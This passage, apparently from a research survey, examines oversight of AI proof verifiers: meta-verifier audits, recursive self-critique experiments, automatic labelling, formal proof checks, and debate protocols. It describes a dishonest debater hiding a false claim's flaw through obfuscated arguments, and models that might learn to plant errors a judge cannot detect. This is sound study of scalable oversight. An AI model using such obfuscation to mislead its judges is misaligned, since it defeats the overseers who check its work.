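DeepSeek's audit is also easier because it ignores missed flaws. Rahman and colleagues' meta-critique looks for them, so it has to check as much of the proof as the original verification did, and the argument that checking one claim is easier than checking many no longer applies. The 96.7% agreement with experts that Kong and colleagues report doesn't show how accurate reference-free audits are, because their meta-verifier was given the expert's analysis.

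### People and models judging critiques of critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising an answer, and whether the same holds at each further level. They used multiple-choice questions:

1. Someone answers the question and explains why.
2. A critic reads two such answers, compares them and gives an answer of their own.
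3. A second-level critic also reads two critiques and then answers.
4. A third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques and then answers.

Everyone in the experiment answers the same question, and nobody has to judge whether a particular criticism is correct. A second-level critic who ignores the critiques and solves the problem from scratch still counts as a success. The experiment therefore measures how much other people's analyses help, which is related to how hard it is to audit a critique but not the same.

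In the first experiment, people judged one another. Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates and took 64 questions from each of five tests, with a limit of 20 minutes per question. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Test | Answer | Critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |
| School mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
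| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | not tested |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | not tested |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | not tested |

Accuracy rose at every level, and the critics' confidence never fell. On every test except mathematics, people at the second level took less time than those who answered alone, despite having more to read. On Chinese reading, the average time fell from 17.8 minutes to 10.3.

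These times leave out the work of the people at earlier levels. Wen and colleagues controlled for this by assuming that each answer or critique takes the same effort. A second-level critique takes five units of effort: two answers, two critiques and the second-level critique itself. With the same five units, three people could criticise the same two answers and vote. The second level beat that vote by 0.2 points on English, 4.0 on mathematics, 1.0 on the civil-service exam and 2.6 on figure puzzles, and it tied on Chinese. One question is worth 1.6 points, so the extra level gained fewer than three questions on any test.

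The third level beat a vote among three second-level critics by 4.2 points on English and 2.6 on mathematics, again a difference of fewer than three questions in each subject.

Another control checks whether critics merely count the answers they have seen. Wen and colleagues took the majority of those answers, breaking ties at random. Second-level critics beat this majority vote by 3 to 9 points and third-level critics by 6 to 7, so they did more than count. The control is of little use for ordinary critiques, because a majority of two answers with random tie-breaking is no more accurate than one answer.

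In the second experiment, people judged the work of two Chinese models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B. The questions were hard enough that the models did better than the people answering alone. The models wrote the answers, the critiques and the second-level critiques, and people gave the final answer at each level:

| Test and model | Person alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging second-level critiques |
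|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

The gain did not persist at the third level, where accuracy fell in three of the four rows. The percentages fit 64 questions per row, so people answered 159 of 256 questions correctly when judging answers, 165 when judging critiques and 164 when judging second-level critiques.

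People beat the model output they were judging in 10 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 8.6 points. This is the most encouraging result for human oversight, since the same people were far behind the models when working alone. But Wen and colleagues report no vote controls for this experiment, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from the critiques and how much from combining several opinions.

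Models judging their own output gained much less. Over full question sets, their critiques at any level seldom improved on their first answers. They did a little better on hard questions, which a model answered correctly in at least one but fewer than seven of ten attempts. Gemma2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B both improved with ordinary, first-level critiques on the hard questions from all three test sets. The second level beat the first in only two of these six cases, both in mathematics, and the third level beat the first in three. Part of the initial improvement may come from how the hard questions were chosen, because a model that was unlucky on a question in ten attempts tends to do better on the next one.

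Wen and colleagues also sorted the results by whether the critic's two inputs were right. When one was right and the other wrong, the two models reached the right answer 42–56% of the time at every level. Picking one at random would give 50%. When both inputs were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B recovered the right answer about 1% of the time. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, these are small models not trained for the task, but the results show that a critique of a critique can amount to repeating what the critic has read.

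### Flaws that a model detects but cannot explain

Audits assume that judging a critique is easier than finding a flaw, an idea that predates proof verifiers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries to help people judge the summaries. They assumed that judging a critique is simpler than judging the summary, just as confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it. Their models also learned to predict whether a critique was valid and helpful, which is an early form of audit.

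One study of summaries gives mixed evidence on whether judging a critique is easier than finding a flaw. When a summary's writer had deliberately hidden a flaw, labellers who saw eight model-written critiques found it 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labellers working alone. The share of the labellers' critiques that the summary's writer considered valid hardly changed (71% and 73%), so the labellers apparently did not accept many more bad critiques. But when labellers compared two critiques, they agreed only about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared two summaries. Agreement should have been higher if critiques were easier to judge, although labellers may also differ on which critique matters more.

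Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can explain every flaw it detects. They let the model choose the better of two answers in two ways:

- by its own estimate of whether each answer contains a flaw;
- by writing a critique of each answer, which a person or a program then rates for severity.

If a model chooses better answers by judging them directly than by relying on its written critiques, it has probably detected flaws that it cannot put into words. This happened on summaries and on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle about satisfying many conditions at once. Relying on critiques worked better for adding six-digit numbers and for a reading test. On summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries are often flawed, without knowing what is wrong with the particular summary.

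If a proof verifier detects that a proof is wrong but cannot locate the error, then under DeepSeek's reward it has to invent a flaw, accept the proof or give a low score without a reason. Even an easy and accurate audit may not recover what the verifier detected.

Later work shows that critiques have improved, but not that the gap has closed. Marro and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth and found that it agreed with the eight models' critiques in 88–96% of cases, while the models' share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. Even the weak models could therefore judge answers much better than they could write them. However, Kong and colleagues found that models still reject invalid proofs for wrong or incomplete reasons. Some of these rejections could be lucky guesses, and others could come from flaws the model detected but could not explain. Repeating the 2022 comparison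 on pairs of proofs of the same theorem would help distinguish these cases, but nobody seems to have done so.

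## Where the chain of audits ends

If a proof verifier needs a meta-verifier, the meta-verifier seems to need a judge of its own, and that judge another. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described this problem years before anyone trained a meta-verifier. It explained that a model could point out flaws in an answer, but people might be unable to judge those flaws either, so another model would have to point out flaws in the flaws, and so on.

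DeepSeek's chain has only two links, the verifier and the meta-verifier, and nothing audits the audits.

### The regress argument

The argument that such a chain must end with humans has four premises:

1. A learned judge makes mistakes, so something has to check it.
2. If another learned judge does the checking, something has to check that judge too.
3. The chain cannot go on forever.
4. Only human judgement can end it.

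Proof verifiers do need to be checked, but that can mean either reviewing every verdict or measuring on a sample how often the judge is wrong, as a laboratory calibrates a thermometer and then trusts its readings. If a meta-verifier has a known, low error rate, its verdicts don't each need another review. However, training changes the verifier's critiques, so the meta-verifier's error rate on last month's critiques may not hold for this month's.

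The second premise assumes that each judge is about as unreliable as the last. Suppose 20% of critiques rest on an invented flaw, and each level of audit catches three quarters of the false critiques that reach it. One level leaves 5% uncaught, two leave 1.25% and three leave about 0.3%. A developer could reasonably stop there without a human in the chain. But if the levels make the same mistakes, adding more soon stops helping, as with repeated audits. The developer also needs evidence from outside the chain that each level catches three quarters.

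The third premise is true when each judge checks the one before it, but models can also check one another in a circle. In a circle there is no final judge, so the verdicts rest on the models' agreement.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Checking that 4² + 1 = 17 is not a multiple of 5 doesn't require an expert, and a calculator does it more reliably than a person. An expert is needed to decide whether the false claim about n² + 1 is a minor error or a fatal one, because that depends on the standard mathematicians apply to proofs. Experts set this standard, so their judgement of severity is final in a way that their judgement of facts isn't. They can be wrong about whether a step is true, as the disagreements among Dekoninck and colleagues' judges showed.

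### Expert labels and their automatic replacement

DeepSeek's chain of audits originally ended with experts, who scored proofs and graded critiques. As the proofs got harder, Shao and colleagues gave the experts several critiques of each proof to help them find errors, and then moved to the automatic labels described earlier. The verifier writes n critiques of a proof, each with a score, and the meta-verifier runs m audits on each critique that reports a flaw. If at least k of the critiques that gave the lowest score pass most of their audits, that score becomes the label. If no critique contains a legitimate flaw, the label is 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

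In the last two training rounds they used no human labels, so they presumably discarded all the leftover proofs. They do not publish n, m or k. They report that the labels matched expert judgement well in quality checks, but give no figure.

How well this works depends on how hard the flaw is to find. Suppose n is 8, k is 2 and the proof has one flaw. Each critique finds it independently with the same chance and then gives the right score, or else finds nothing and gives 1. The audits make no mistakes. These are the possible results:

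| Chance that a critique finds the flaw | Right label | Discarded | Labelled 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 74.5% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 18.7% | 38.3% | 43.0% |

A proof whose flaw the verifier finds 10% of the time is more than twice as likely to get a label of 1 as the right label. When the label is 1, the next verifier loses reward for finding the flaw. With 64 critiques, the chance that all of them miss this flaw is only about 0.1%, but for a flaw that each critique has a 1% chance of finding, it is 53%.

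The rules can also discard a proof whose flaw is well established. Suppose three critiques of the n⁵ − n proof cite the false claim about n² + 1 and give 0.5, and a fourth cites the same claim, calls it fatal and gives 0. Only one critique supports the lowest score, so if k is 2, the rules, read literally, send the proof to the leftovers. A verifier most needs an expert's standard when critiques disagree about how severe a flaw is, so discarding these proofs removes useful training examples.

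Most of the human work in this system came at the beginning. People wrote the scoring rules, scored the first proofs and graded the critiques that taught the meta-verifier what a reasonable objection is. The quality of the automatic labels depends on how well that training carries over to later, harder proofs. Experts looked at the new labels only during the quality checks, which is why the missing figure matters.

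### Flaws that come with evidence

A witness can end the chain without an expert's opinion of the whole proof. Marro and colleagues' benchmark depends on this. They define a critique as a claim plus a witness, and a judge with a limit on effort upholds the claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. The judge never certifies the whole answer.

A question enters the benchmark only if its author's answer survives criticism from every other model. Another model then answers the question, and the author either accepts that answer or attacks it. Only attacked answers go on to the debate and vote described earlier, and humans decide when the vote is split.

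People had to settle disputes about only 44 of 1,819 answers, plus 17 disputes about the questions or their authors' answers. Including preliminary runs, they decided 186 claims, and Marro and colleagues put the labelling work at about 90 person-hours. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours to label 200 solutions step by step. The tasks differ, but the comparison suggests that asking experts narrow questions can save much of their time. The final decisions were not purely human, however, because the adjudicators could use any tool, including language models. They could also skip questions outside their competence.

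The protocol is weakest when no critic attacks an answer. The critics accepted 1,201 of the 1,819 answers, and the protocol counted all of these as correct. Marro and colleagues later used GPT-5.4 to compare pairs of answers to the same question that no critique had refuted. They found that the answers contradicted each other in 160 of 3,779 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The contradiction rate was 14–18% in pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% between the strongest models. These rates probably understate the errors, because two wrong answers can agree.

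A proof verifier could attach witnesses too. A program could confirm the counterexample n = 4 and reject a claim that the factorisation fails at n = 2, where both sides equal 30. But a correct calculation can be irrelevant. A critique could object that 3² + 1 is not a multiple of 3 when the proof never claims that it is. Something still has to check that the proof makes the claim the witness refutes, which is a much smaller job than judging the proof. A model can often do it by comparing two sentences. Witnesses help less with unjustified leaps, which may have no counterexample.

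### What formal proof can end

When a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a formal proof, the chain of audits ends there because nobody has to judge the proof's steps. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses what was meant. Suppose a model formalises the n⁵ − n problem with n as a natural number, and Lean accepts its proof. The problem was about every integer, so the proof doesn't cover the negative ones. The gap is easy to close here because (−n)⁵ − (−n) = −(n⁵ − n). In research mathematics, a statement may depend on dozens of definitions, and a small mistake in one of them can make the theorem trivial.

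Marro and colleagues make this point about statements too. They add that many tasks are hard to formalise, and that translating an ordinary proof can take more work than writing it. They also argue that if an AI system's formal proof is too long to inspect, people are forced to trust the system they wanted to evaluate. That last argument seems wrong, because Lean checks a proof of any length, so people don't need to trust the system that wrote it. They do have to inspect the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

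*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a formal check of this kind as a training reward. Its method, PROOF-R1, trains language models on logic problems whose premises come in both ordinary and formal language. For each step, the model lists the earlier statements used, the conclusion and the rule of logic applied. A solver then looks for a situation in which those statements are true and the conclusion is false. If none exists, the conclusion follows, and later steps may rely on it.

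Suppose the premises are that managers have access and that Alex is not a manager. If the model concludes that Alex has no access, the solver finds a case where Alex has access for another reason, so the step fails. Each step gets a reward between 0 and 1, depending on which checks it passes. The reward for a correct final answer goes only to the steps that the answer depends on.

No learned judge grades the steps, so the model cannot earn reward for steps that only look correct to one. PROOF-R1 improved answer accuracy for four models on three logical reasoning benchmarks. But every problem came with formal premises, which Olympiad proofs lack. A model would have to translate each Olympiad proof, and the translation would then need to be checked.

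### When agreement is enough

Agreement among models can end the chain of audits if it is good evidence of truth. Suppose two judges each give the right verdict on 90% of critiques. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of critiques and are right on 98.8% of those. If instead both are wrong on the same 6% of critiques, they agree on 92% and are right on only 93.5% of those. A developer who looks only at the agreement rate would choose the second pair, even though its agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is right.

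To tell the pairs apart, the developer needs critiques with known grades, from experts or from a check such as a witness. Agreement between models can therefore save most of the labelling, but the developer still needs some of these grades to measure how reliable that agreement is. Kohli's nine judges were sometimes wrong even when unanimous.

### Recursive reward modelling and debate

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modelling as a way to extend human judgement up a chain of audits. A user first trains a simple assistant by judging its work. That assistant then helps the user judge a more capable one, which helps with the next. To evaluate a research paper, for example, the user could rely on an assistant that checks whether the experiments were done correctly.

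The paper compares this to a company in which managers evaluate only their direct reports. The user takes part at every level but does a smaller share of the work at each successive one. DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier are related in a similar way, except that no human took part in labelling for the last two rounds.

The proposal depends on two conditions that also matter for audits. First, the user has to divide the evaluation into parts that leave nothing out, because a model may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. DeepSeek's audit leaves out missed flaws, which only the score reward covers. Second, errors must not build up from one level to the next. If both conditions hold, the paper argues, one can show that the whole hierarchy is sound by an argument like mathematical induction. But induction needs every step to be certain, and if each level preserves the user's intentions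 with 95% probability, ten levels preserve them with about 60%. The paper leaves open whether training can correct errors fast enough to prevent this.

Irving and colleagues propose debate as the natural limit of pointing out flaws, then flaws in those flaws, and so on. Two models answer a question and then take turns making statements. A human decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and each model is rewarded for winning. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

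A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument and ignores the rest. Suppose a model called Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to say how many lie below 500 and how many above. At least one of her figures is wrong, and her opponent Bob picks a half she counted wrong. They repeat this on that half, and after about ten halvings a single number is left. The judge only has to check whether it is prime.

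Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H(q, x) be the judge's verdict on question q after reading statement x. With one statement, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true", such as whether a checkable proof exists. If an opponent may reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is true". For an audit, this means there is a proof that survives every critique. Each further reply adds another "there is" or "for every".

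If the number of replies can grow with the length of the question, two perfect debaters and a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. So a limited judge can end a very long chain of audits, as long as both debaters play perfectly.

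The only experiment in "AI safety via debate" used images. A classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The players could choose misleading pixels but could not falsify them, whereas a model that defends a proof can state false mathematics.

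### Flaws that nobody can locate

Perfect play is a strong assumption. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater splits a false claim into parts so that neither side can tell which part is false. Suppose x is the product of two huge primes and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can show with a fast test that x is not prime. But to name the false range he would have to factor x, which no known method can do in a reasonable time, so every part of Alice's argument looks fine to the judge.

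A proof verifier is in Bob's position when it can tell that a long proof is wrong but cannot find the error.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest model can win using a polynomial number of steps, whereas the original framework could require exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the complete argument in a form humans can judge, which gives up the main advantage of a short debate.

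In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) note that obfuscation had arisen by itself in experiments that Barnes published in 2020. Their debate protocol lets Bob, the estimator, express doubt without locating the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The larger his error, the more she gains if she is right about the direction and the more she loses if she is wrong. The debate continues with that subclaim, and human judgement replaces Bob's estimates in the last round.

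Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and claims that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she gains nothing on average from obfuscation.

If Bob cheats by giving low probabilities to true subclaims, an honest Alice keeps choosing the ones he underrates until he has to concede or a human judges the last one. The stakes rise each round, so her final gain exceeds all her earlier losses.

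The protocol requires an argument that does not depend too heavily on any one part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. In their example, two thirds of studies support a drug. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

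Mathematical proofs fit this condition poorly. If a proof needs all ten of its steps, and each fails with probability ε but no two fail together, the proof fails with probability 10ε. That makes ρ 10, the highest possible value for ten steps, whereas the protocol saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. An honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the decomposition. With ρ = 10 and d = 3, that is 1/10,000, and Bob's own errors must be smaller still. The bound on his computation also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10.

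When no stable argument exists, the prover loses even if the claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish a true but unstable argument from a false one.

### Experts and proofs they cannot check

The argument for ending the chain with experts is that they do not have to understand the whole proof. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 on page 1729 is the first mistake, and Bob replies that it follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until the dispute narrows to one inference. The judge may not know what a "forgetful functor" is, but can still see from the form of the inference whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

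Some evidence on judging critiques supports this. People in Wen and colleagues' experiments usually did better than the model output they were judging. Even GPT-3.5, standing in for a person judging much stronger systems, agreed with Marro and colleagues' human adjudicators, though most of the complaints it judged were sound.

One argument against ending the chain with human experts is that they already miss errors. Verifiers found critical errors in proofs that Huang and colleagues' human graders had given full marks. Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is plausible. They suggest using several judges, training them, or finding out which questions people judge badly. Marro and colleagues warn that models might learn to construct errors that a judge of narrow claims cannot detect, and concede that even narrow claims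 may one day be too hard for people to judge.

The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper reports that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. The last three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the error. Experts thus made a mistake in a proof about how to check arguments and did catch it, but only after the preprint had circulated.

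Much of the disagreement is about whether a dispute over a proof can always be reduced to a question that a person can judge. It can when the proof spells out its inferences and someone can locate the error. It may not be possible when the flaw is hidden, or when the dispute is about whether specialists would accept a gap, because a judge from outside the field does not know their standard. A developer then has to choose whether to accept or reject unsettled proofs by default. Rejecting them discards some correct proofs, including, perhaps, the most original. Accepting them rewards the proof generator for writing proofs that are hard to check.
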